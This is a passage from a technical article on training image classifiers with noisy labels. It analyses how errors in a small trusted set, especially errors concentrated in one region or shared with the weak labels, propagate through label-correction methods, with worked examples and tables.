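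Wu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the corrected labels themselves, which few papers report. With 40% uniform noise and a noise-free trusted set, correction cut the share of wrong labels from 36% to 5.5% on CIFAR-10 and from almost 40% to 16% on CIFAR-100.

Taraday and Baskin (2023), in *Enhanced Meta Label Correction for Coping with Label Corruption*, instead give the trusted set more influence. Their correction network, called the teacher, has its own image classifier, which they train directly on the trusted labels. A gate then weights the teacher's prediction against the weak label for each pool photograph. They also compute the meta-gradient more accurately, and each training epoch took half as long as in Meta Label Correction.

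With 1,000 correct trusted images on CIFAR-10, the one-step version reached 91.8% accuracy at 20% pool noise and 90.7% at 90%. Accuracy barely fell as the weak labels got worse, so most of the information about classes must have come from the trusted set, although the networks had already learned general features from unlabelled images. This works well when the trusted labels are correct, but leaves little to offset their errors when they are wrong.

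The gate can also learn errors from the trusted set. To train it, Taraday and Baskin replace half of the labels in each trusted batch with different ones and teach the gate to tell the original labels from the replacements. In one version, the replacement is the class, other than the trusted label, to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. For a young fox that the zoologist labelled as a dog, that class is probably "fox". The gate would then learn to accept "dog" for this photograph and reject "fox". Taraday and Baskin don't discuss this case, because they assume that the trusted labels are correct.

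### Why a new label is riskier than a weight

Reweighting can only shift influence among labels already in the pool, whereas label correction can create an error. When it replaces a photograph's correct label with a wrong one, the photograph stays in training at full weight, so the pool has a misleading example in place of a correct one. Wu and colleagues observed this even without a trusted set, when a method called Joint Optimization overwrote correct labels as it replaced all labels with the model's predictions.

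Correction can do the most harm when few of the pool's labels are wrong. If the software mislabeled 5% of the photographs, the other 95% already have correct labels, which correction can only keep or make wrong. Most replacements can only help if the software mislabeled 70%.

### A vote among the nearest trusted photographs

A simple corrector shows how many of the zoologist's mistakes reach the pool. It gives each pool photograph the majority label of its k nearest trusted photographs, meaning those most similar in the features of a trained network. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) uses such neighbours to flag suspicious labels and suggests that they could also supply new ones. The vote is also a reasonable stand-in for Meta Label Correction because, as derived above, that method's new labels settle at the proportions among similar trusted photographs.

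Assume that all k neighbours show the same animal as the pool photograph, and that each trusted label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. With three neighbours, the vote fails if two or three of the labels are wrong:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For an ε of 10%, this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. The table gives the share of wrong labels in the corrected pool:

| ε | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
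|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

These figures are exact for two classes. With more classes they are upper limits, because the wrong votes may split.

With one neighbour, the corrector has the same error rate as the zoologist. When ε is 5%, using five neighbours instead reduces the number of wrong labels in the pool from 50,000 to about 1,200. Voting helps much less as ε rises, with five neighbours dividing the error rate by about 43 when ε is 5% but only by 3.5 when it is 20%.

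It is optimistic to assume that all the neighbours show the same animal as the photograph being labelled. If one trusted neighbour in 20 shows the other animal, then at an ε of 10% each vote is wrong 14% of the time, and a vote of five leaves 2.2% of the pool mislabelled instead of 0.86%. Using more neighbours makes these mismatches more common, because the additional neighbours are less similar to the photograph. If a class has only ten trusted photographs, a vote of five already uses half of them.

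Independence matters even more. Suppose the survey has equal numbers of dogs and foxes, and all the errors are foxes labelled as dogs. If ε is 10% overall, 20% of the trusted foxes are mislabelled. A vote of five then mislabels 5.8% of the pool's foxes and none of its dogs, or 2.9% of the pool. This is more than three times the rate for errors spread evenly over both classes.

The theory of nearest-neighbour classifiers shows the same contrast. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, prove that with symmetric noise such a classifier approaches the best possible one as fast as it would with correct labels. With asymmetric noise it still classifies most examples correctly, but the noise makes it get a few wrong. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) constructs a case in which the ordinary vote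 among neighbours never reaches the best classifier, however much data it has. Where noise has made the wrong label more common than the right one, adding neighbours makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong label.

### The break-even point

The pool noise rate is ρ, and e is the share of pool photographs that the corrector gets wrong. If the corrector relabels every photograph, the pool's error rate changes from ρ to e, so correction lowers the error rate only when e < ρ.

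The next table follows a corrector with an error rate of 10% through a million photographs. It assumes two classes, and that the corrector is equally reliable on photographs that the software got right and on those it got wrong:

| Pool noise before | Wrong labels fixed | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
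| 5% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

In the cleanest pool, correction fixes 90% of the software's mistakes but adds enough new ones to double the number of wrong labels. The final count doesn't depend on the second assumption, because a corrector that tends to repeat the software's errors fixes fewer labels but also makes fewer correct labels wrong.

For the nearest-neighbour vote, e depends only on ε and k, so the break-even condition gives the highest gold error rate at which correction still helps:

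| Pool noise | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 19.6% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 28.7% | 32.7% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 36.3% | 39.0% |

The limits in the last column hold only for independent errors and perfect neighbours. If all the errors are foxes labelled as dogs, the limit for five neighbours and 10% pool noise drops from 24.7% to about 16%. Real correctors also leave less room for the zoologist's mistakes, because they leave some labels wrong even when the zoologist makes none, as with the 16% of wrong labels that remained on CIFAR-100.

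The break-even point moves if the corrector is more cautious and changes a weak label only when all five neighbours agree on a different one. With 5% pool noise and an ε of 20%, relabelling everything would raise the error rate to 5.8%. The cautious rule fixes about 16,400 labels per million and introduces about 300 errors, so the rate falls to 3.4%. It leaves two thirds of the software's mistakes in place, which seems acceptable when the pool is already quite clean.

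Counting wrong labels may underestimate the harm to the final model. If the software's mistakes are scattered, a network that hasn't memorised them can often still learn the right class from the surrounding photographs. The corrector's mistakes are clustered, because similar pool photographs share the same trusted neighbours. If a whole cluster of young foxes is labelled "dog", the network can easily learn to call them dogs. The breakdown rate, which compares finished models, could therefore be lower than the break-even point for labels.

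### When corrected labels train the next corrector

Most correctors run more than once. In Meta Label Correction, the corrected labels train the main model, whose features then help to produce the next corrections. Taraday and Baskin argue that this dependence causes confirmation bias, in which a model's own errors become its training labels. They gave the teacher a separate network for this reason.

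Suppose the voting corrector runs twice. In the first round, three of the five trusted neighbours of some young foxes have the label "dog", so the corrector relabels these foxes as dogs by three votes to two. The second round adds the relabelled photographs to the reference set. The five nearest neighbours of each young fox are now other young foxes from the pool, all labelled "dog", so the vote is five to zero. These votes are copied from the same trusted labels and add no new evidence, but a rule that requires unanimity would now accept the label.

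Repeating the correction also strengthens correct majorities, so it helps wherever most of the trusted neighbours are right. But after the second round, nobody can tell a narrow majority from a large one. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) found that using the whole training set as a reference is a disadvantage when noise is high, so it keeps only the examples with a low cumulative loss. This should remove scattered errors, but a patch of examples wrongly labelled "dog" would also have a low loss once the model had learned that label, and would pass the filter.

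Errors can also build up gradually. Suppose the zoologist's mistakes put wrong labels on 5% of the pool in every round, and each new corrector also repeats half of the errors in the labels it is trained on. Ignoring overlap between these two sources of error, the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, then 8.75%, and approaches 10%. In general, if the direct error rate is e₀ and the repeated share is γ, the limit is e₀ / (1 − γ). If 8% of the pool's labels were wrong at the start, the error rate would exceed its original level in the third round.

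One protection is to keep the weak label in the mixture, as Wu and colleagues do in every round. *Meta Label Correction with Generalization Regularizer* (Tong, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the weak label much less influence. Each new label is 20% the previous corrected label and 80% the current prediction, so after three rounds the original label contributes only 0.8%. The method also picks its own trusted examples from the pool, based on how steady each example's gradient is during training. It could therefore trust a wrong label that the network learns smoothly.

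A correct trusted set limits errors in the loop, because its labels help correct the corrector's mistakes in each round. Wrong trusted labels add to those errors, because they are reused in every round and no correct label for the same photograph offsets them.

### A guarantee for repeated correction

Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, claim a theoretical guarantee that performance does not fall even when a round produces poor new labels. Their trusted photographs have no weak labels, so part of the classifier learns to imitate the weak-labeling software and generates them. A small correction network then trains on 80% of the trusted set to predict trusted labels from weak labels and image features. Each pool label becomes a weighted average of the original weak label and the corrections from all rounds so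 far, with weights determined using the remaining 20% of the trusted set.

Write ȳ₀ for the weak labels, ȳ₁ to ȳ_K for the corrections, and R for the expected risk, meaning the average loss over all possible data. If the weights minimise R, then:

R(weighted average) ≤ the smallest of R(ȳ₀), R(ȳ₁), …, R(ȳ_K)

The proof is short. We can put all the weight on the best single set of labels, so the optimal weights cannot do worse than that set. We can also give a new round a weight of zero, so adding it cannot raise the minimum.

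The result is correct, but it assumes that the weights minimise the true expected risk, which nobody can compute. In practice, the algorithm minimises the loss on the held-out trusted labels, with imitated weak labels in place of real ones. Of 1,000 trusted photographs, only 200 are available for this. The inequality also concerns the risk of the labels, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on them gets no worse.

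The guarantee also doesn't account for errors in the trusted labels. Lin and colleagues list the need for a "genuinely clean" set among the method's limitations. The proof works for any risk function, including one that counts agreement with a zoologist's mistaken labels, so it doesn't protect the pool from those mistakes.

Suppose the survey has only dogs and foxes. Young foxes make up 10% of the photographs, and the zoologist labels all of them as dogs. The software gets 5% of labels wrong, scattered over all the photographs. Measured against held-out trusted labels, the weak labels appear wrong 14% of the time. A corrector that has learned the zoologist's mistake appears perfect, so the algorithm gives it all the weight, and the pool's true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The inequality still holds for the risk the algorithm measured, which fell from 14% to zero.

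Random errors do much less harm here. With two classes and a random error rate of ε in the held-out set, labels with a true error rate of x appear to have an error rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)x. At an ε of 10%, true rates of 5% and 10% look like 14% and 18%, so the better labels still score better. The held-out set needs to be large enough to detect the smaller gap, and since the algorithm uses cross-entropy, random errors will also push it towards less decisive labels.

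Wrong validation labels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% noise in both the training and validation labels, where the errors depended on the image. The classifier that scored higher on the noisy validation labels (46.5% against 45.9%) scored lower on the correct labels (65.8% against 69.9%).

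The weighted average itself is clearly useful. Lin and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 correct trusted labels, with and without it. The accuracies are from the end of training:

| Pool noise | Ordinary training | Latest correction only | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 62.9% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| Uniform, 60% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 43.5% |
| Flips between similar classes, 40% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 60.5% |
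| Dependent on the image, 40% | 41.4% | 48.6% | 55.4% |

Under uniform noise, a corrector that relied only on its latest round did worse than no correction even when every trusted label was right, so its breakdown rate there was zero. The weighted average fixed this, but accuracy still fell during training. At 60% uniform noise, it dropped from 47.9% at the best epoch to 43.5% at the last, so the guarantee for the labels did not extend to the classifier. Ordinary training reached 53.9% at its best epoch, so a user who knew when to stop training would have done better without correction.

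### Missing tests with wrong trusted labels

None of these correctors appears to have a published test with errors in its trusted set. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* comes closest, but its noisy validation set is a sample of the pool. Taraday and Baskin corrupt some labels on purpose, but this is not an equivalent test because the algorithm has a record of which ones they are.

The available experiments vary the number of trusted labels instead. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Decoupled Meta Label Purifier* (2023), which separates label correction from classifier training, tried between 10% and 100% of the clean validation images in Clothing1M. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, its accuracy was 75.5% with a tenth of the clean data and 77.3% with all of it, while their own method went from 78.2% to 80.2%. Removing 90% of the trusted labels therefore lowered accuracy by only about two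 points for both methods.

If scattered errors only weakened the signal from the trusted set, an ε of 5% should therefore do very little harm on a dataset like this one. This reasoning doesn't apply to one-sided errors, because a random tenth of the trusted set contains them in the same proportion as the whole set.

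## When a noisy trusted set is good enough

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, which validates on a noisy sample of the pool, reports better results than label correctors that had 1,000 clean labels. It justifies noisy validation with a theorem that the classifier most accurate on noisy labels is also the most accurate on correct ones, provided that within every class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.

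### Why the best classifier stays the best

Suppose 70% of fox photographs are labeled "fox" and 30% are labeled "dog". A classifier that answers "fox" for a fox matches the label 70% of the time, and one that answers "dog" matches it 30% of the time, so "fox" scores higher even against the noisy labels. If the correct label is also the most common one for cats and for dogs, no classifier can score higher against these labels than one that gets every photograph right.

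For the general case, write P(i) for the share of photographs in class i, Tᵢⱼ for the probability that class i gets label j, and Cᵢⱼ for the share of class i that the classifier assigns to class j. Then:

noisy accuracy = Σᵢ P(i) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The theorem requires Tᵢᵢ > Tᵢⱼ for every class i and every other class j. The inner sum is an average of the Tᵢⱼ, weighted by the classifier's answers, so it is largest when all the weight is on Tᵢᵢ. Only a perfect classifier achieves this for every class. Its noisy accuracy equals the share of labels that are correct, or 70% if every class is like the foxes. Chen, Ye and colleagues proved essentially the same result earlier, in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). The proof doesn't require the noisy set to come from the pool, so it also applies to a zoologist's labels.

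The proof assumes that the noise depends only on the class, which rules out a zoologist who mislabels mainly young foxes (the next section covers such errors). It also assumes that a perfect classifier exists, so every photograph must show clearly which animal it contains. Suppose 20% of foxes have the label "dog" and all dogs have correct labels. A blurred photograph that is 60% likely to show a fox then has only a 48% chance of having the label "fox", so the noisy labels favour "dog" even though "fox" is the better answer.

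The theorem breaks down at the thresholds from the first section, where a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one. For ten classes with 40% of labels wrong, the margins are:

| Noise | Correct label | Most common wrong label | Lead | Theorem fails at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, true class excluded | 60% | 4.4% | 55.6 points | 90% |
| Flip2 | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 66.7% |
| Flip | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |

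*LiLAW* (2025) points out that a class can meet the condition even if most of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors are spread over many classes. But the theorem can fail even when the overall error rate, ε, is very low. If foxes make up 5% of the photographs and 60% of them are labelled "dog", ε is only 3%, yet a classifier scores higher on the noisy labels by calling every fox a dog than by calling every fox a fox.

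The size of the lead also matters below the limit. Chen and colleagues show that a classifier's clean error is at most the gap between its noisy accuracy and the best possible noisy accuracy, divided by the smallest lead of any class. A classifier one point below the best possible noisy accuracy could therefore have a clean error of up to five points with the flips in the table, and up to 1.8 points with the uniform noise.

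### Ranking imperfect classifiers

In practice, people usually choose between imperfect classifiers, and the theorem doesn't imply that noisy labels rank them correctly. Suppose the survey has equal numbers of dogs and foxes, and 30% of the foxes are labeled "dog". Classifier A gets ten more dogs right than classifier B but 20 more foxes wrong, so A makes ten more mistakes. On the noisy labels, A gains ten points for the dogs. It loses an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for each extra mistake on a fox, or eight in total. A therefore scores two points higher than B on average, although every condition of the theorem holds.

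Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that uniform noise is the only kind that preserves the choice of the best model for every dataset and every set of classifiers. With K classes and a share η of wrong labels, uniform noise gives:

noisy error = η + (1 − Kη/(K − 1)) × clean error

As long as the bracket is positive, a lower clean error always means a lower noisy error, even when the classifier is imperfect. This follows from the same symmetry that protected the absolute error in the reweighting experiments.

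Other kinds of noise can lead to a poor choice of model. Toner and Storkey trained decision trees of increasing depth on data with 42% pairwise label flips. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the highest at any depth. A neural network trained on the same data did not have this problem, because its noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time.

They then tested whether a noisy validation set can tell a neural network when to stop training. Over ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, it did as well as a clean set in 93% of cases. Their criterion was generous, since overlapping uncertainty ranges from three runs counted as a match. One such match, on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, was 58.0% accuracy with noisy validation and 62.7% with clean. On two datasets where they raised the noise step by step, the noisy and clean sets led to nearly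 the same accuracy up to the theorem's limit, but the accuracies diverged immediately beyond it.

Chen and colleagues compared clean and noisy validation labels on Clothing1M, which has real label errors. They chose the best epoch using either 14,000 clean labels or 14,000 random labels from the noisy pool. For ordinary training, the chosen models reached 69.0% accuracy with clean validation and 69.1% with noisy validation. For DivideMix, a stronger method that trains two networks, the combined predictions reached 74.7% with clean validation and 74.2% with noisy. Correct labels brought little or no advantage for choosing an epoch at this size.

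### What a noisy label is worth

A noisy set also has to be large enough. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. With n validation labels, the probability that the measured noisy accuracy is off by t or more is at most:

2 × exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 labels, the measured accuracy has at least a 99% probability of being within 5.2 points of the true noisy accuracy. With 25,000 labels, the margin is 1.0 point. The bound applies to one classifier chosen in advance. To cover the best of 100 classifiers, the margin for 1,000 labels must be 7.0 points. Label correction adjusts thousands of labels to suit the validation set, so this simple bound doesn't cover it.

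With two classes, we can work out what the errors cost. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the class, and a classifier has a clean accuracy of a. It agrees with a noisy label if both are right or both are wrong:

noisy accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

The gap between two classifiers is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the same factor that weakened the early signal in reweighting. When ε is 20%, a five-point gap shrinks to three points.

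Label errors hardly change the random variation in the comparison. Only photographs on which the classifiers disagree affect the gap, and with two classes, exactly one classifier is right on each. Such a photograph counts as +1 or −1, whether or not its label is correct. If the classifiers disagree on a share D of the photographs and their true accuracy gap is d, the variance per photograph is D − d² with clean labels and D − (1 − 2ε)²d² with noisy ones. Both are close to D when the gap is small compared with the disagreement.

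Since the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, a gap that is 0.6 times as large needs 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many. M noisy labels are therefore worth about M(1 − 2ε)² clean ones:

| ε | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth | Noisy labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 | 1,235 |
| 10% | 640 | 1,563 |
| 20% | 360 | 2,778 |
| 30% | 160 | 6,250 |
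| 40% | 40 | 25,000 |

The true values are slightly lower because noisy labels increase the variance a little. If one classifier is right on every disagreement, clean labels make the comparison almost trivial, and the formula considerably overstates the value of noisy labels.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) give a correction in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that has the same drawback. Subtracting ε from the noisy error and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers the clean error on average, but the division magnifies random variation, by 1.67 times when ε is 20%. They use such corrections to decide which data to buy, given the price and noise of each type.

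The formula also helps decide how to spend an annotation budget. Suppose the survey can pay for 3,000 labels, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If it collects three labels for each of 1,000 photographs and takes the majority vote, the resulting labels have an error rate of 10.4% and are worth about 630 clean labels. Single labels on 3,000 photographs are worth 1,080. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove that single labels on more examples are better for finding the more accurate of two classifiers. Their theorem is about comparing classifiers, so it doesn't settle how to label a trusted set for label correction.

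### Correcting labels with labels from the pool

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* goes beyond choosing a model and uses the noisy set to change labels. It begins with an encoder, a network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder first learns from the images alone, without labels. The correction stage then repeats four steps:

1. **Split.** The algorithm divides the pool at random into a training half and a validation half. On CIFAR-10, each has about 25,000 images.
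2. **Fit.** It fits a linear regression that predicts the labels in the training half from the embeddings.
3. **Update.** It applies the regression to the validation half and adjusts the training labels to reduce the squared error there.
4. **Resample.** It puts the adjusted labels back into the pool and draws a new split, so that labels from the old validation half can change too.

The stage ends when the labels hardly change between rounds or when it reaches a fixed limit. For 50,000 images, the formula for this limit gives 29 rounds, which is enough for a 99.99% chance that every label has been in the training half at least once. The method then selects images whose corrected labels agree with those of their neighbours. It retrains the encoder with these labels, treats the other images as unlabelled, and returns to the correction stage.

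A linear regression has an exact solution, so the update needs no trial training step. For photograph i in the training half, it is:

change in label i = c × Σᵥ a(i,v) × (label of v − prediction for v)

The sum is over the validation photographs, and c is twice the learning rate divided by the number of those photographs. The influence a(i,v) equals hᵢᵀ(HᵀH)⁻¹hᵥ, where hᵢ and hᵥ are the embeddings of photographs i and v, and H contains all the embeddings in the training half. The influence tends to be large when the two photographs are similar and of an uncommon kind.

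Suppose validation photograph v shows a fox but is labeled "dog". The mistake doesn't alter that round's predictions, which come from the training half. It only changes the label's "fox" entry from 1 to 0 and its "dog" entry from 0 to 1. Compared with a correct label, it therefore adds c × a(i,v) to the "dog" entry of every training photograph i and subtracts the same amount from the "fox" entry. If the regression includes a constant term, the influences of v add up to 1 over the training half, so each mistake shifts a net total of c, however large the pool is. Among 100 identical young foxes that resemble nothing else, each would receive c/100.

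Many validation labels act together, and their effect depends on how their error rate compares with that of the training half. Suppose each half contains 100 of these young foxes, and 30 of those in the training half are labeled "dog". The regression predicts "dog" with a value of 0.30. Correct validation labels would lower the "dog" entry of every young fox in the training half by 0.30c, and labels with 5% errors would lower it by 0.25c. Labels with 30% errors would leave it unchanged, and labels with 40% errors would raise it by 0.10c.

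This deduction, which is not in the paper, conflicts with the large corrections in the experiments. A random sample of the pool has about the same error rate as the rest, so the update, taken literally, should leave most labels almost unchanged, apart from chance differences between the halves. The consistency theorem doesn't resolve the conflict, because a regression that gives these foxes 0.70 for "fox" already classifies them all correctly and can't become more accurate. The large corrections probably depend on something beyond this formula. The new labels may in effect come from the regression's top guesses, which would be "fox" for every young fox.

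### Results with a noisy validation set

The full method did very well on benchmarks. The comparison method here is the Decoupled Meta Label Purifier from the previous section, which also uses a linear model but needs a clean validation set:

| Dataset and pool noise | Ordinary training | Purifier, clean validation | *Set a Thief*, noisy validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | 82.7% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
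| CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | 26.1% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 90% | 16.8% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes 40% | 77.1% | 93.9% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | 8.8% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes 40% | 44.5% | 68.4% | 75.6% |

The uniform noise must include the true class among the possible replacements. Otherwise, at 90% noise, all ten labels would be equally common in every class and no method could learn from them. With it included, 19% of the labels in each class are correct and each wrong label accounts for 9%. A validation half of 25,000 images has about 2,500 per class, so the correct label appears about 475 times and each wrong one about 225 times. In a noisy set of 1,000, the expected counts would be 19 and 9, and chance could make a wrong label the most common in one or two of the ten classes.

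Much of the accuracy comes from the encoder and its retraining. Without the correction stage, the method reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10 at 80% uniform noise, so correction added 3.1 points. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, correction added nine points. The method also worked on real label errors, which probably don't depend on class alone. It reached 76.0% on Clothing1M, compared with 70.9% for ordinary training and 75.8% for Meta Label Correction, which uses clean labels.

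Another experiment asked whether it helps to pick validation labels that look correct. It compared a random sample with three kinds of selected set: images with a low loss, images whose labels agree with their neighbours, and images near the centre of a cluster, labelled by cluster. The figures are the shares of correct labels on CIFAR-10 after the correction stage alone:

| Validation set | Uniform 50% | Uniform 80% | Similar classes 20% | Similar classes 40% |
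|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 92.0% | 74.4% | 91.9% | failed |
| Agreement with neighbours | 93.3% | failed | 93.7% | 82.7% |
| Clusters | 89.8% | 84.3% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Random sample | 94.3% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 93.0% |

The random sample gave better results than the selected images every time. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* attributes this to bias in the selected set, which covered only part of the range of images in the pool. Selection favours easy images, and a validation set without difficult images gives little guidance on how to label them.

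### Is the comparison with clean labels fair?

In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, again using the correction stage alone, the noisy validation set worked better than the usual set of 1,000 clean images and about as well as clean sets of 1,500 to 3,000. Larger clean sets outperformed it.

The noisy set is much larger than the clean one. At the default setting it contains 25,000 labels, so it took roughly 8 to 17 noisy labels to replace one clean label. Resampling widens the difference, because over several rounds nearly every label in the pool is used for validation. The result shows that a large noisy set can replace a small clean one, but not that errors in a trusted set of 1,000 labels are harmless.

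The effective-size formula gives only a loose check, because it applies to comparing two finished classifiers, whereas here the labels help to produce new labels. With ten classes and replacement labels drawn uniformly from all of them, including the true class, noise multiplies accuracy gaps by one minus the nominal noise rate. Squaring that factor makes 25,000 noisy labels equivalent to roughly 16,000 clean ones at 20% noise and 1,000 at 80%. The reported range lies between these values. With light noise, the quality of the embeddings may also limit the correction before the number of labels does.

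In the wildlife survey, the pool has plenty of labels for choosing between models. Suppose the only classes are dogs and foxes, and errors are symmetric and depend only on the class. If the zoologist's error rate ε is 5%, the 1,000 trusted labels are as useful for this as 810 clean ones. At a pool noise rate of 30%, about 5,100 random pool labels are equally useful, and the survey has a million. For correcting labels with the published update, however, those 5,100 would give almost no push in the right direction, while the zoologist's labels would give five sixths of the push that perfect ones provide.

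## Errors concentrated in one region or shared with the weak labels

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 trusted photographs show young foxes, and the zoologist labelled all 20 as dogs. Every other trusted label is correct, so the gold error rate is only 2%. A corrector that copies labels from similar trusted photographs will find only the label "dog" on young foxes. If the pool has the same mix of animals, it contains about 20,000 young foxes, and the corrector labels all of them as dogs.

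Twenty mistakes scattered at random would do almost no harm. If each pool photograph is labelled by a majority vote of its five nearest trusted photographs, and those five show the same animal as the pool photograph, an ε of 2% leaves about 78 wrong labels in a million.

### The local error rate

The vote depends on the error rate in one region, meaning a group of photographs that look alike to the network. If region r makes up a share wᵣ of the pool and the zoologist mislabels a share εᵣ of its trusted photographs, the corrected pool has an error rate of:

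Σᵣ wᵣ × f(εᵣ)

Here f is the probability that the vote fails. It stays near zero while εᵣ is low and then climbs steeply, so a low error rate everywhere costs far less than a high one in a single region. The next table spreads the same 20 mistakes over larger and larger regions. The overall gold error rate is 2% in every row:

| Trusted photographs in the region | Share mislabelled | Wrong labels per million in the pool |
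|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20,000 |
| 25 | 80% | 23,600 |
| 40 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 50 | 40% | 15,900 |
| 100 | 20% | 5,800 |
| 200 | 10% | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 78 |

The worst case is a region where a few labels are correct, because the wrong labels usually outvote them. The damage also grows if the region is more common in the pool than in the trusted set. If young foxes made up 5% of the pool, the 20 mistakes would produce 50,000 wrong labels.

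A transition matrix handles this kind of error much better. Suppose a survey's trusted set contains 500 dogs and 500 foxes, and 20 of the foxes are young ones labelled as dogs. The "dog" group is then 3.8% foxes, which moves the decision boundary from a dog probability of 0.50 to 0.48. This shift alone would not cause clear photographs of young foxes to be misclassified. Label correction is more vulnerable to such errors than the matrix or the single weighting curve of *Meta-Weight-Net*, neither of which can single out young foxes.

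### Evidence from concentrated noise

A limited search found no study that puts structured errors into a trusted set for label correction. The closest experiment, in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023), varied which groups of people the trusted set covered. The method learns from the trusted set which observed labels to believe. In the pool, 20% of the majority group's labels and 40% of the minority group's were wrong. The method held up when the minority made up from 20% to 80% of the trusted set, but got worse on some datasets when one group heavily dominated.

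Tjandra and Wiens kept all the trusted labels correct, so their result concerns missing trusted labels. Wrong ones are probably worse, because a corrector with no trusted young foxes has to rely on the weak labels or on other foxes, while 20 mislabelled young foxes would directly support the wrong answer.

Label errors in an ordinary training set can do more harm when they are concentrated than when they are spread at random. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they spread the changes at random, a network still reached about 100% accuracy. They then grouped the images of each digit into clusters of similar images, picked one cluster per digit and gave all its images the same wrong label. This also changed about 20% of the labels, but accuracy fell to about 80%.

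Their explanation is that a network tends to predict the most common label among nearby training examples, as a vote of neighbours does. When errors are random, the wrong label is rarely the most common one. When errors are concentrated, most neighbourhoods are either entirely correct or entirely wrong, so the expected accuracy is one minus the noise rate. This is the same one-for-one loss as in the first row of the table above.

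An earlier study, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), found that networks also tolerate errors that favour particular wrong classes, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than any other. The labels for young foxes fail this condition, even though the labels for foxes as a whole easily meet it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues build a theory on this distinction in *Label Noise*. Their "relative signal strength" measures how well the noisy label probabilities at each point indicate the clean ones, and they use it to bound a classifier's excess error.

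Label errors also do more harm in some regions than in others. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on simulated points from up to ten classes. The most harmful errors fell on points far from any class boundary, where the true class was obvious, and changed each label to the most plausible wrong class. These errors lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

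This finding means the zoologist's mistakes are more worrying far from the boundary than near it. Blurred photographs that look halfway between a dog and a fox lie near the boundary, so mislabeling them changes little. A definition that wrongly counts every young fox as a dog mislabels clear photographs far from the boundary and effectively creates a new boundary around them.

Errors concentrated in one region are also harder to find. In the benchmark by Goswami and colleagues, the best error detector overall compares each item's label with those of its nearest neighbours. On all 16 datasets, it scored 2 to 11 points lower on errors that depended on the item's features than on uniform errors. If every label in a region is wrong, neighbouring labels all match, so this kind of detector flags none of them.

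The missing experiment, which would vary how concentrated the trusted set's errors are, would be easy to build. Inouye, Ravikumar and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Selection under Localized Label Noise via Corrupt Validation*, describe a procedure that gives neighbouring examples the same wrong label. They apply it to training data to choose settings that withstand such noise. The same procedure could place 20 errors in a trusted set of 1,000 as one patch of 20, four patches of five or 20 separate spots. The gold error rate would stay at 2%, so any difference in the corrected pool would come from the concentration alone.

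### Reviewers who see the weak label

Some projects save time by showing the expert the software's label and asking for a correction. If the expert accepts a wrong suggestion, the trusted set and the pool contain the same mistake.

Suppose the software mislabels 20% of the photographs, and reviewers accept 30% of its wrong labels and all of its correct ones. The gold error rate is then 30% of 20%, or 6%. The table compares these shared errors with independent ones at the same rate, in a survey of 1,000 trusted photographs with two classes:

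| | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels correct | 800 | 752 |
| Only the weak label wrong | 140 | 188 |
| Only the trusted label wrong | 0 | 48 |
| Both labels wrong | 60 | 12 |
| Measured pool noise | 14% | 23.6% |

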